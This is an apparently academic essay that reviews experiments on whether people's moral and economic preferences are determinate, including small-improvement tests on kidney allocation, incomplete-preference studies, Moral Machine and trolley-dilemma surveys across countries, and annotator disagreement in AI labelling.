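Hoeffler and Ariely also compared easy and hard practice in their experiment with annoying noises. Some of the 84 students first chose between sounds that differed only in the points they earned, which would later count towards their pay. Others had to weigh loudness, duration and points against each other. All of them then made 45 harder choices and rated the sounds. The students who had practised on easy choices felt surer of their preferences than the others did, but they did not differ significantly in how often they contradicted their final ratings.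 Easy practice can therefore make people more confident without making them more consistent, so a researcher who treats growing confidence as a sign of discovery may be misled.

Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't show whether a person had discovered their preferences or constructed them. In *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV) using advanced information*, Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues classify preferences as well formed from the start, discovered through experience, shaped by an earlier price, or inconsistent. People with discovered preferences and people with shaped ones can give equally consistent answers. They differ in how they would have answered from a different starting point, which one person's answers can't show.

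Waiting doesn't solve the problem either. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* reviews research with contradictory findings on how long constructed preferences last. Some preferences faded within minutes, while others lasted for years.

### Moral judgment after deliberation

There is much less evidence on moral questions, because researchers rarely lead people to different initial judgments and then let them deliberate for long. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much when they had been told to reflect as when they hadn't, but the reflection lasted about a minute. People whom Caviola and colleagues prompted to reflect on imaginary populations more strongly preferred the one with the greater total welfare. Reflection may have helped them discover what they value, but a shift in one direction doesn't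 establish that people who start with different judgments would converge.

Some informal observations by Kahneman, in emails that Sugden published, come closer to the right test. They concern two questions about a theatre-goer who has lost either a ticket or its value in cash. When people are asked only one of the questions, many are unwilling to replace the lost ticket, but they are still willing to buy a ticket after losing the cash. Kahneman asked people both questions in a row. Those who began with the ticket question often switched from not buying to buying when they reached the cash question, while those who began with the cash question chose to buy both times. If people only wanted to look consistent, the ticket-first group would have stuck with not buying. The asymmetry suggests that people regard the cash question as the better guide to what they want.

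People did not converge on an answer to the disease problem. Those who saw that they had chosen one programme when the question was about lives saved, and the other when it was about deaths, were dumbfounded. Neither wording seemed to them to reveal what they really preferred. Kahneman concluded that for some choices the "true self has no answer", which is close to what indeterminacy means here. He gives no numbers, and a dumbfounded person might still find an answer after a week's thought. But the contrast is useful, because the same procedure did produce convergence on the other problem.

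Interviews can show in more detail how people reach a view. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. They first asked which facts about a patient should matter, then presented three pairs of patients and asked for reasons. Two of the pairs came from the earlier experiments in which many people had changed their answers.

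While explaining their decisions, four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether some fact was relevant. One had said that the hours a patient could work afterwards shouldn't matter, then got stuck on a pair and began to use working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or low confidence in their decisions. Many said that giving each fact a weight was close to what they were doing, but they could only say which facts weighed more, not by how much.

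Participants also simplified hard choices in ways that could easily have been different. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it seemed small next to the difference in years of life gained. The same person treated having dependents as a yes-or-no matter, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers it or two. Another chose a patient because ten more years would let that parent leave behind a young adult instead of a child, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

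Keswani and colleagues describe this as a dynamic process of constructing preferences, but they also call it learning, and the interviews fit both descriptions. The person who began to count working hours may have cared about quality of life all along and only then noticed that the hours were relevant. Or they may have needed something to break a tie, and would have picked another fact if the conversation had gone differently. Each person was interviewed only once, so nobody knows whether a different first question would have led them to a different view.

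### Comparing where people end up

To find out, a researcher could randomly divide people into two groups and start each with a different question. One group might first discuss whether the widower may keep his wife's letters, and the other whether a company may impersonate the dead. Both groups would then judge the chat program, spend a month considering the same balanced set of arguments and cases without talking to each other, and judge the program several more times.

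Suppose that 70 percent of the letters group and 40 percent of the impersonation group would let him keep the program at first, and that by the end nearly everyone gives the same answer each time they are asked. If the groups are still at 70 and 40 percent, the starting question has determined the settled verdict of at least 30 percent of people. If both have moved to 55 percent, discovery becomes more plausible, though the shared arguments may have moved both groups to that figure, or the starting question may have swayed some people one way and as many others the opposite way. Repeating the experiment with a different balanced set of arguments would help check whether the arguments caused the convergence.

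If a person's judgment depends on where their reflection starts, that is evidence of indeterminacy only if they have no reason to trust one starting point over the other. Ana might decide that the question about impersonation misled her because it made her think of fraud. Her value could then settle the case even though some lines of reflection lead her to a different verdict. Kahneman believed that people can often tell which of their conflicting answers is more truly theirs, usually the one they give when calm and thinking broadly. Sugden doubts this and suspects that people's views about their true selves also change with the context.

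Stable judgments after practice therefore don't show that there was a verdict beforehand. Ana's value might not have settled the question of the program in January but settled it by March, because she spent February deciding what respect for the dead would mean for her. Her answers in March would be sincere, steady and supported by reasons, and a researcher who met her only then couldn't tell that the verdict was new. The researcher would also need her answers from January, and answers from people who started from different positions.

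## Testing whether a small improvement decides a hard choice

Unlike repeating or rewording a question, the small-improvement test changes something that should affect the verdict. A researcher finds two options that a person cannot rank, makes one slightly better, and checks whether the person now prefers it.

Suppose Ana has to say which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A has waited four years longer, but patient B would gain five more years of life. Ana thinks that neither choice is better. The researcher then tells her that A would live a month longer than she had assumed. If we call this improved option A+, the argument has three steps:

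1. Giving the kidney to A is neither better nor worse than giving it to B.
2. A+ is better than A, because the only difference is that the patient lives a month longer.
3. A+ is not better than B, because a month is too little to settle the choice.

If A and B were exactly equal, anything better than A would also be better than B, including A+. That contradicts step 3, so A and B are not exactly equal, although neither is better.

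### If the options are not equal

*Hard cases of comparison* (Messerli and Reuter, 2016) reviews several views of how A and B could then be related. Joseph Raz holds that such options are incomparable, so Ana's value doesn't rank them at all. Ruth Chang thinks they can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, in which the options differ in value but the difference favours neither. Derek Parfit and James Griffin similarly describe them as roughly equal, or in the same league.

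John Broome thinks instead that "better" is vague here, in the way that "bald" is vague for a man with thinning hair. If so, and there is no fact about whether A is better than B, step 1 isn't simply true, and the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from it.

The remaining possibility is ignorance. A traveller with a suitcase in each hand may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after slipping a letter into one, though airport scales would show a difference. Donald Regan takes as a working hypothesis that all options are comparable in this way. If Regan is right, step 1 or step 3 is false, but Ana can't tell which, so her answers would be the same as if her value didn't settle the choice.

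### How noise imitates a missing verdict

Ana could also give these answers if she regarded A and B as exactly equal and her judgment were a little noisy. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation worth two years of a patient's life. Adding a month to A's life then raises Ana's chance of choosing A only from 50 to 51.7 percent. A researcher would need about 14,000 answers to each version to have a good chance of detecting the rise. With fewer answers, the researcher could easily conclude that the improvement made no difference.

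She can avoid this by trying a series of larger improvements. Suppose, as in the earlier kidney example, that Ana's values make A's four extra years of waiting worth somewhere between two and eight years of life, with no exact figure. B would gain five more years of life than A. A becomes clearly better only if the researcher adds more than three years to A's life, and B only if she takes away more than three. Between these limits, Ana's values don't determine which is better.

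Between the limits, Ana might toss a mental coin, or she might pick an exchange rate between waiting and life at random each time from the range her values allow. The table shows how often she would choose A in each case, compared with a person with a definite preference whose choices are somewhat noisy.

| Change to A's life | Exact tie, with noise | No verdict, coin toss | No verdict, new exchange rate each time |
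|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years shorter | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years shorter | 16% | 50% | 17% |
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years longer | 84% | 50% | 83% |
| 4 years longer | 98% | 100% | 100% |

A definite preference makes the share rise steadily. Coin-tossing produces a flat region with a jump at each end, so a flat region is evidence against a definite preference. But a steady rise is poor evidence for one, because the last column is almost identical to the first.

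Twenty answers to each of the five versions would be enough to test one person. With two years added, someone with a definite preference should choose A about 17 times out of 20, and someone choosing at random about 10 times. Boerstler and colleagues collected up to 600 kidney choices per person in two weeks, so 100 answers is feasible. A researcher who pools answers from many people needs about 200 answers to each version to measure the change between two versions to within ten percentage points. She must also find each person's own undecided interval first, because stable disagreement between people could keep the pooled share choosing A at 50 percent.

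The improvements have to extend past both ends of the interval. If the noise in Ana's judgments were worth ten years of life, the share of times she chose A would rise only from 42 to 58 percent between the second and fourth rows, which looks nearly flat. The last row would reveal the noise, because she would still choose A only 66 percent of the time. Ana should also compare A+ with A directly, to confirm that she regards the extra time as an improvement.

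### Lawyers, artists and two days off

Messerli and Reuter ran the first experiments on the argument, using choices about people's own lives. They asked 99 people to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as an artist, and allowed the answer "neither better nor worse". The same people then answered again with two extra days of holiday added to the law career, and finally compared the law career with and without the extra days. Another 97 people answered the same questions about jobs at two similar law firms.

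When one law firm offered extra holiday, 85 percent of the 92 people who had called the firms neither better nor worse now preferred it. Of the 42 people who had given that answer about law and art, 79 percent gave it again. A second experiment compared an evening with friends to an evening of sport and used a dollar as the improvement. Of the people who had no preference at first, 60 percent still had none, while 77 percent of those choosing between two fitness clubs took the dollar.

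Fewer people showed the whole pattern than these figures suggest. Of the 33 people who twice declined to rank law and art, only 20 said law with the extra holiday was better than law without it. The other 13 may have thought two days were trivial in a whole career, so their second answer isn't evidence of anything unusual. About a fifth of the participants endorsed all three steps for law and art, and about a sixth did for friends and sport. Messerli and Reuter describe this pattern as a failure of transitive reasoning, but it is a contradiction only for someone who uses "neither better nor worse" to mean "equal".

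Messerli and Reuter also argue that ignorance doesn't explain the results. Most people know what an evening with friends is like, so uncertainty about the facts is an unlikely explanation. And if people had only failed to detect a tiny difference in their own preferences, they think the incentive should have made it obvious. This second argument works only if the uncertainty is smaller than the incentive. For example, two days of holiday won't settle the choice for someone whose uncertainty about her own preference amounts to two weeks.

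A third experiment suggests that the undecided interval is that wide. Seventy-one people who couldn't rank law and architecture said how many extra days of holiday would decide the choice. Those asked about law wanted 11.4 days on average, and those asked about architecture wanted 7.0. These averages imply an interval of about 18 days.

Messerli and Reuter used the same answers to test whether the careers were strictly incomparable. If they were, people would choose the improved career only for the sake of the holiday, so those who valued holidays more should have asked for fewer days. How much people valued holidays was almost uncorrelated with how many days they asked for (−0.07), which Messerli and Reuter take as evidence for rough equality or parity. But people who value holidays more should need fewer days on those views too, since each day improves the career more for them. And with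 only 71 people, the true correlation could be as strong as −0.3.

### Letting people decline to choose

Economists call a person's preferences incomplete if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. They usually test for this with gambles, because they can then pay people according to their answers.

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice between a gamble and a sure sum at a small cost. They concluded that preferences are significantly incomplete. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) object that this conclusion assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a wish to keep options open. Someone who has a definite preference but hasn't worked it out yet would also pay for time to think.

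Cettolin and Riedl's own experiment is closer to a small-improvement test. Participants worked through a list of 21 choices between two urns, and drawing a ball of the winning colour paid €15. The chance of winning from one urn was known and fell from 100 percent to zero in steps of five percentage points. The other urn always held the same unknown mixture. Participants could also say they were indifferent, in which case a random device chose for them. Someone with a definite preference should report indifference at most once, because another five percentage points should break any tie. After excluding 20 people who made plainly bad choices at the ends of the list, Cettolin and Riedl found that 17 of the remaining 35 reported indifference at least twice, mostly in consecutive rows.

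People seem to have cared about a difference of five percentage points, because when a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, 90 percent called themselves indifferent at most once. When the unknown urn's prize rose to €20, the rows where people were undecided shifted towards higher chances in the other urn, as expected if they were considering a range of possible mixtures.

Some participants may have liked leaving the choice to chance. Cettolin and Riedl tested this with a further task in the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019). About half of the people with the unusual pattern behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, a third behaved as if they preferred to randomise, and the rest behaved in ways consistent with both. That leaves clear evidence of incompleteness for about a quarter of all participants. Even their indecision came from not knowing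 what was in an urn, and looking inside would presumably have ended it.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to separate people's uncertainty about the facts from their uncertainty about what they want. They asked 639 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was, while another paid $9 or $11. Participants could say that they preferred one gamble, ranked the two equally, or didn't know how they ranked them. They had a reason to answer honestly because an algorithm would later use their rankings to pick a gamble for them, ignoring any comparisons they had marked "don't know".

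Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 percent of comparisons. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability of each outcome, 37 percent still used the answer. So most of the indecision concerned how much risk to take. Participants also distinguished indecision from indifference. When both gambles were identical, 93 percent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 percent answered "don't know". People tended to answer "don't know" when the gambles' payoffs were far apart and to report ties when the payoffs were closer.

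Still, a person can have a definite attitude to risk without knowing what it is. In a further experiment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs, and 36 percent of people answered "don't know" when the ranking depended on two hidden sums. These people lacked information about the payoffs, so a "don't know" answer doesn't by itself identify indeterminacy.

Participants also made the same comparisons as forced choices, with only the two gambles as possible answers. They reversed 14 percent of the strict preferences they had stated in the other format, and 95 percent of participants reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti take these reversals as a sign of incompleteness that people don't report directly. But each person had stated about 44 strict preferences, so even if noise reversed only 7 percent of them at random, about 96 percent of people would reverse at least one. The reversals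 were most common on the questions where other people had answered "don't know", which is stronger evidence of incompleteness, although noise would also cause more reversals when people value the two gambles almost equally.

Moral questionnaires can also let people decline to choose. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) develops mathematical models of people who may decline to say which patient should receive an organ. Such a model needs to represent why they decline. If Ana declines because two patients seem nearly equal, she should do so less often as the differences between them grow, but she may do so more often if her reason is that each patient is far ahead in a different respect. AI developers also need to make a system decline in the right cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that additional training made language models express indecision more often, but that they still misjudged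 when it was appropriate.

### Choosing differently on purpose

People who give different answers to the same question may be doing so deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students choose between the same pairs of gambles several times. When the repetitions were far apart, 90 percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question. The researchers then told the students that they would ask each question three times in a row, and did so. Seventy-one percent still gave different answers, almost always on questions where neither gamble was clearly better.

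Forgetting can't explain why students varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row, and their moods are unlikely to have changed within seconds. In a later questionnaire, 79 percent of those who had done so said they had varied their answers deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. Twenty-nine percent of the students also paid at least once to have a computer toss a coin for them. Twenty-three percent changed their answers only when the repetitions were far apart, which fits passing influences better than deliberate variation.

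When Agranov and Ortoleva asked people to choose between ways of dividing money among other participants, 42 percent also gave different answers to a question they saw three times in a row. Fairness may be one reason. If Ana believes both patients deserve a chance at the kidney, she might choose A twice and B once to express that belief. A researcher who treated her changing answers as noise or indeterminacy would then be wrong, because they would come from a definite moral view.

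Deliberate randomisation can also produce a flat region. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva kept one option fixed, varied the other across a list of questions, and let people randomise between the two. Most people randomised in most of the questions, over very large ranges of values. A researcher who finds a flat region should therefore offer Ana a coin toss between the patients at a small cost. If she pays for it, she probably values the chance itself. If she sees no reason to prefer the toss to either patient, it becomes more plausible that she has no verdict.

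### Consistent judgments about an unfamiliar war

If people's values left most trade-offs open, we might expect them to contradict themselves when they judged many new ones in a row. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, found that few people did. They asked 1,745 American adults about a fictional war in which the winning country can bomb civilians to make its enemy surrender sooner. In one scenario, six million soldiers will die if the country bombs nobody, but almost all of them will live if it kills four million civilians. Participants could choose either extreme or, in most scenarios, something in between.

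Each participant judged 21 scenarios, which varied in how many soldiers were at risk and how many soldiers each civilian death would save. Participants judged the full set twice. In one version, the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers were volunteers. Seventy-one percent of participants chose a compromise at least once.

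To check for contradictions, Guzmán and colleagues used the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a standard test from economics. Suppose a participant thinks that saving more lives is always better. In one scenario, she could save six million soldiers and no civilians, but chooses to save three million soldiers and one million civilians. She must also think her choice is better than saving five million soldiers and no civilians, since that is worse than the option she rejected. In another scenario, she could save four million soldiers and one million civilians, but chooses to save five million soldiers and no civilians. This contradicts her first choice, because it implies that saving five million soldiers and no civilians is better than saving three million soldiers and one million civilians. The full test also looks for contradictions that emerge only from a chain of several choices.

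The 21 scenarios allowed up to 152 violations. Simulated participants who chose at random had a median of 61. Simulated participants who responded to the numbers in each scenario as real people did on average, but made each choice independently, had a median of 45. Between 71 and 78 percent of real participants, depending on the version of the story, had no violations, as did about 60 percent of those who compromised. Participants also responded sensibly to changes in the story. They gave more weight to civilians when the soldiers had volunteered and less when the civilians had supported the war.

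Someone who passes this test has made choices that a single complete ranking of the outcomes could have produced. This is good evidence that they weren't answering at random across a wide undecided interval, as in the coin-toss column of the table above. It doesn't show that they had the ranking beforehand, and neither did the orderly noise prices in Ariely and colleagues' experiments. Guzmán and colleagues think the mind constructs a ranking for each situation and then discards it. The war study took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether the same people would construct the same ranking a week later.

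A person can even pass the test without weighing the lives at all, by always picking the midpoint between the two extremes because she has no idea what is right. Rounding aside, she will never violate the axiom, because her choices are the ones that maximise the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. This inflexible rule therefore produces consistent compromises, which Guzmán and colleagues claim no such rule can do. It can't explain everyone's answers, since participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. A further 21 percent of participants chose the same extreme every time, which also guarantees a perfect score.

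The rule matters in a dispute with the psychologist Joshua Greene, whose theory explains moral dilemmas as a conflict between an emotional alarm and deliberate reasoning. Greene responded to the study by saying that his theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered that it can't explain why the compromises are consistent. A habit of choosing the middle option would explain some of that consistency without the weighing system they propose.

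The study also required participants to choose one option per scenario, so those who thought several were reasonable couldn't say so. A small-improvement test could identify these participants. Suppose a participant chooses to spare two million civilians and save three million soldiers. The researcher could ask whether sparing three million civilians and saving one and a half million soldiers would have been just as acceptable, then add 10,000 saved soldiers to that alternative, and later 200,000. If the participant still doesn't prefer either option, her ranking has a gap that couldn't be seen from her consistent choices.

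## Comparing cultures on new dilemmas

The tests so far look for indeterminacy in one person's values. Researchers have also put new dilemmas to people in many countries, sometimes to enormous numbers of them, and answers often differ between countries. This could mean that nobody's values settle these cases, or that everyone's do but in different ways.

### Forty million decisions about car crashes

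Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported the largest such comparison in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors to a website they launched in 2016 saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one dilemma, the car could hit three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these decisions. Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models.

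The dilemmas came in sets of 13. Twelve of them, in pairs, tested six attributes: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, younger or older, female or male, fitter or less fit, and higher or lower social status. Each dilemma also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth dilemma used a random mixture of characters.

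Because the site assigned attributes at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one by subtracting one average from another:

effect of age = share of younger groups spared − share of older groups spared

The effect of age was 0.49. Every dilemma about age had a younger and an older group, and exactly one survived, so people must have spared the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49). The effect of staying on course was only 0.06, a split of 53 to 47.

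The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues examined six personal characteristics, such as gender, income and religion, and found that none reversed any preference. Both men and women spared female characters more often than male ones, for example, but men did so by a smaller margin.

Awad and colleagues then calculated the nine effects for each of 130 countries and grouped the countries by similarity. They found a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe, an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern cluster of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

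The clusters make the countries look more different than they are. Before grouping them, Awad and colleagues rescaled the effects so that countries varied equally on every attribute. A disagreement about staying on course, where all countries were close to indifferent, therefore counted as much as one about pets. Countries mostly differed in the strength of their preferences, not the direction. In all 130 countries, the effect of age was above 0.3, so people spared the younger group at least 65 percent of the time.

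The visitors were also self-selected. About 70 percent were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the census, only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. But reweighting assumes that, say, older women who visit such a site think like older women who don't.

Some differences between countries may come from how people understand the case rather than from what they value. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, which Awad and colleagues presume is because they are used to rules being broken. Crossing on red may be reckless in one city and the only practical way to cross in another. So two people could agree about how much recklessness should count and still choose differently.

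### What single answers leave out

The site could generate about 26 million dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice. To estimate the effects, Awad and colleagues had to assume that a person would give the same answer wherever a dilemma came in the set. They checked this by comparing the average effects at each position, from first to thirteenth, and found them very similar. But averages can stay the same while individuals change their answers in opposite directions, as happened in Converse's political surveys.

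The averages are weak evidence of how consistently individuals answer. If every visitor had a 74.5 percent chance of sparing the younger group, the formula would give a flip rate of 2 × 0.745 × 0.255, or 38 percent. If about three quarters of visitors always spared the younger group and the rest never did, the flip rate would be zero. Any rate in between also fits the result for age, and another forty million single answers wouldn't narrow the range.

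Visitors also couldn't decline to choose. The dilemmas about age had equal numbers of characters on each side, so only the random dilemma could set one child against three elderly people. The average effects are therefore weak evidence of how people weigh age against the number of lives, which is where their values are most likely to be indeterminate.

### When equal treatment is an option

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the site's format hid a preference for equality. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each attribute. For instance, some participants had to say whether cars should save women and kill men or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the two groups equally.

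When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent saved the women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9 percent chose it. Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two formats at random, so the two groups should have been alike, and at least 85 percent of people would presumably give both answers, depending on the format. A large majority in a forced choice may therefore reflect only a slight preference, which determines the choice when gender is the only information given. About 80 percent also chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. The number of lives was the only factor on which most people still favoured one side.

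Awad and colleagues replied to Bigman and Gray that the wording made equality attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where the equality option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. But 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore gender, so wording can't explain that result.

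The reply also included unpublished data from 585,531 visitors to the Moral Machine, who had used sliders to say how much each attribute should matter. Most sliders for gender and fitness ended up at or near the middle, which meant equal treatment, but those for age still favoured the young. People's choices had favoured executives over homeless people, but their sliders favoured treating the two equally. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own choices, which may have biased their final settings towards those choices.

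Awad and colleagues also pointed out that anyone who thought age shouldn't matter could have ignored it when choosing. Such a person would spare the younger group half the time. If 80 percent of visitors had done this, the effect of age could have been at most 0.20, even if everyone else had always spared the young. The actual effect was 0.49. Either the visitors were very different from Bigman and Gray's participants, or many people who want cars to ignore age can't or don't ignore it themselves.

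Choosing equal treatment can be a definite verdict, as when a person says that cars should be programmed to ignore gender. But someone who couldn't decide might also choose it as the closest thing to declining, because neither format let people say that they had no view. Awad and colleagues allow that the two methods may bring out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified", or that both may measure a single stable set of preferences. To find out which is true, a researcher would have to give the same people both formats more than once.

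### Trolley cases in 42 countries

The website also had a section with three older dilemmas. Two of them, Switch and Footbridge, were versions of the cases Switch and Push that Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers. In the third, Loop, the side track leads back to the main one, and the five people survive only because the body of the person on the side track stops the trolley. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. On average across countries, 81 percent endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries.

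In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier American experiments in 45 countries. People in every cultural cluster objected more to a killing when the killer used physical force. In the Western cluster, force mattered more when the victim's death was a means of saving others, but the evidence for this was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters. Collectivist and individualist cultures did not differ strongly in their judgments. Few studies include people outside the modern economy. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes one exception, in which indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to judge by the greater good.

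The order of the cases varies much less between countries than the level of approval does. Similarly, in the ratings of deaths that Gregory and colleagues collected, comparisons between causes of death were steady but the dollar values were arbitrary. Perhaps people everywhere have a definite view that pushing is worse than switching, but many have no definite view on whether switching is permissible. The percentages alone don't show this, since people with firm views on each case could produce the same figures.

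Social pressure may partly explain why people endorse sacrifice more in some countries than in others. Awad and colleagues found that people endorsed sacrifice less in societies where it is hard to form new relationships, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries. Earlier research, mostly in Western countries, had found that people distrust those who endorse sacrifice. Looking untrustworthy does more harm where friends are hard to replace. This pressure could change what people value, or only what they are willing to say.

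In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants to estimate how many people out of 100 would find a sacrifice acceptable, and then how likely they themselves would be to make it. The two groups' estimates of other people's views did not differ significantly, but the Chinese participants said they were less likely to act. Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese participants cared more about the people who would disapprove. The study is small, the Chinese participants were on average 13 years younger, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But in an earlier comparison they cite, 81 percent of American and 52 percent of Chinese participants chose to act in the switch case.

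### Cultures that are divided in the same way

A question can also divide people in similar proportions across cultures. In a large international study, Hannikainen and colleagues described a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and asked whether anyone in it could have free will. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reanalysed their data and found that 47 percent of participants said yes and 53 percent said no. The split did not differ significantly between regions. Men and women were also divided in similar proportions over whether a shipwrecked sailor is to blame for pushing another off a plank to survive. Knobe concludes that people find these questions puzzling for some reason more basic than their culture, but does not know what it is.

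Stich and Machery object that many intuitions differ between groups. The blogger Stephen Downes quotes their count of 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report such differences. Knobe replies in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that the central finding of those studies usually appears in every group. Both can be right, since groups may favour the same answer but differ in how strongly they favour it, as countries did on the Moral Machine.

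The split over free will is more relevant to indeterminacy than how often groups differ, but it could come from people who firmly disagree or from people who waver.

### Two countries, asked twice

Suppose a researcher asks people in two countries whether the company should delete the chat program that imitates the dead woman, and asks them again a month later. In each country, the same share of people say "delete" both times. The table shows four possible results.

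| | Flip rate about 5% | Flip rate 45–50% |
|---|---|---|
| **60% say "delete" in both countries** | Each country contains the same mix of firm views | People in both countries waver |
| **65% say "delete" in one, 45% in the other** | People have firm views, and the mix differs | People waver, but something local tilts their answers |

A survey that asks each person once can show whether countries' answers differ, but not whether each person's answers are stable. The Moral Machine, the trolley studies and the free-will study all have this limitation.

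The bottom left cell, where people keep the same verdict but the countries differ, is evidence against indeterminacy in the individuals' own values. It indicates that different determinate values are common in each country. The researcher would still have to check that people in both countries understood the case in the same way, and that their steadiness didn't come from fear of disapproval or a habit of breaking ties in one direction.

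The bottom right cell would look the same in a single survey. Perhaps newspapers in one country call these programs "ghosts" and newspapers in the other call them "memorials", and people with no settled view judge them by whichever word comes to mind. The difference between the countries would then be a framing effect.

Indeterminacy is a serious possibility in both cells on the right. When people in very different cultures waver to the same extent, the cause is unlikely to be any one culture's upbringing or vocabulary. But they could just as easily all be ignorant of the right answer as share values that don't determine one, so researchers would still need to run the tests they use on individuals.

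### Whether humanity has a verdict

Stable disagreement between countries is relevant to indeterminacy only if they are supposed to share the value in question. Whether disagreement shows that morality itself is indeterminate is a separate question. A company that sells the same product everywhere might want to know what people in general think of such programs, and the answer would depend on how the company combines their views.

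Suppose one country has 80 million people, of whom 45 percent would delete the program, and the other has 20 million, of whom 65 percent would. If every person counts equally, 49 percent favour deletion and the company keeps the program. If every country counts equally, 55 percent do and the company deletes it. If the company counts whoever answers its survey, the result depends on who responds. Awad and colleagues considered these three ways of weighting countries and called each of them "both justifiable and open to criticism". A rule that requires a majority in each country would produce no verdict.

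If one of these rules is right, the shared value favours one option, though the company may not know which. If none is right, there is no fact about what the two countries jointly favour, even though every citizen has a firm opinion. The choice of rule would not matter if the figures were 65 and 55 percent, because all four rules would then favour deletion.

The strongest preferences on the Moral Machine pass this test. People in all 130 countries favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and younger characters over older ones, so any way of weighting the countries gives the same direction. But some collective decision rules don't just add up preferences. In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by age. A rule that protects individuals in this way can override even a preference found in every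 country.

Pooled answers are harder to interpret when some respondents have no view. Suppose that 30 percent of people always say "delete", 20 percent always say "keep", and the other half are swayed by the wording of the question, so that four out of five of them say "keep". The survey will show 60 percent for keeping the program, although people with a settled view favour deleting it by three to two. Asking everyone twice might not reveal the problem unless the researcher also changes the wording, because the same wording could sway the people without a view the same way both times.

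## Separating error from real disagreement among annotators

Suppose an AI developer wants to know which chatbot messages harm grieving people. It shows five annotators a message in which a chatbot imitating a dead woman tells her husband how lonely it gets when he stays away. They rate the message on a five-point scale from "harmless" to "very harmful", and each picks a different point. One may have clicked the wrong button, another may have read the message as a joke, a third may think that everything such a chatbot writes is harmful, and a fourth may have had no view and picked the middle.

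The developer could average the ratings, ask more people or throw the example away. Averaging makes sense if the ratings are noisy estimates of one shared answer. If they reflect firm, opposed views, the average may be a view nobody holds.

### Sources of variation in a label

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a measurement that can go wrong in several ways. The label that annotator i gives to example j in session t depends on five quantities:

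Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μⱼ is the reading of the example that annotators share, and δᵢⱼ is the difference between that reading and annotator i's own. The term βⱼ is the example's difficulty, ρᵢ represents the annotator's lasting tendencies, such as strictness, and σᵢⱼₜ represents passing influences, such as fatigue. A developer who assumes that every example has one correct label sets δᵢⱼ to zero and treats all remaining variation as error.

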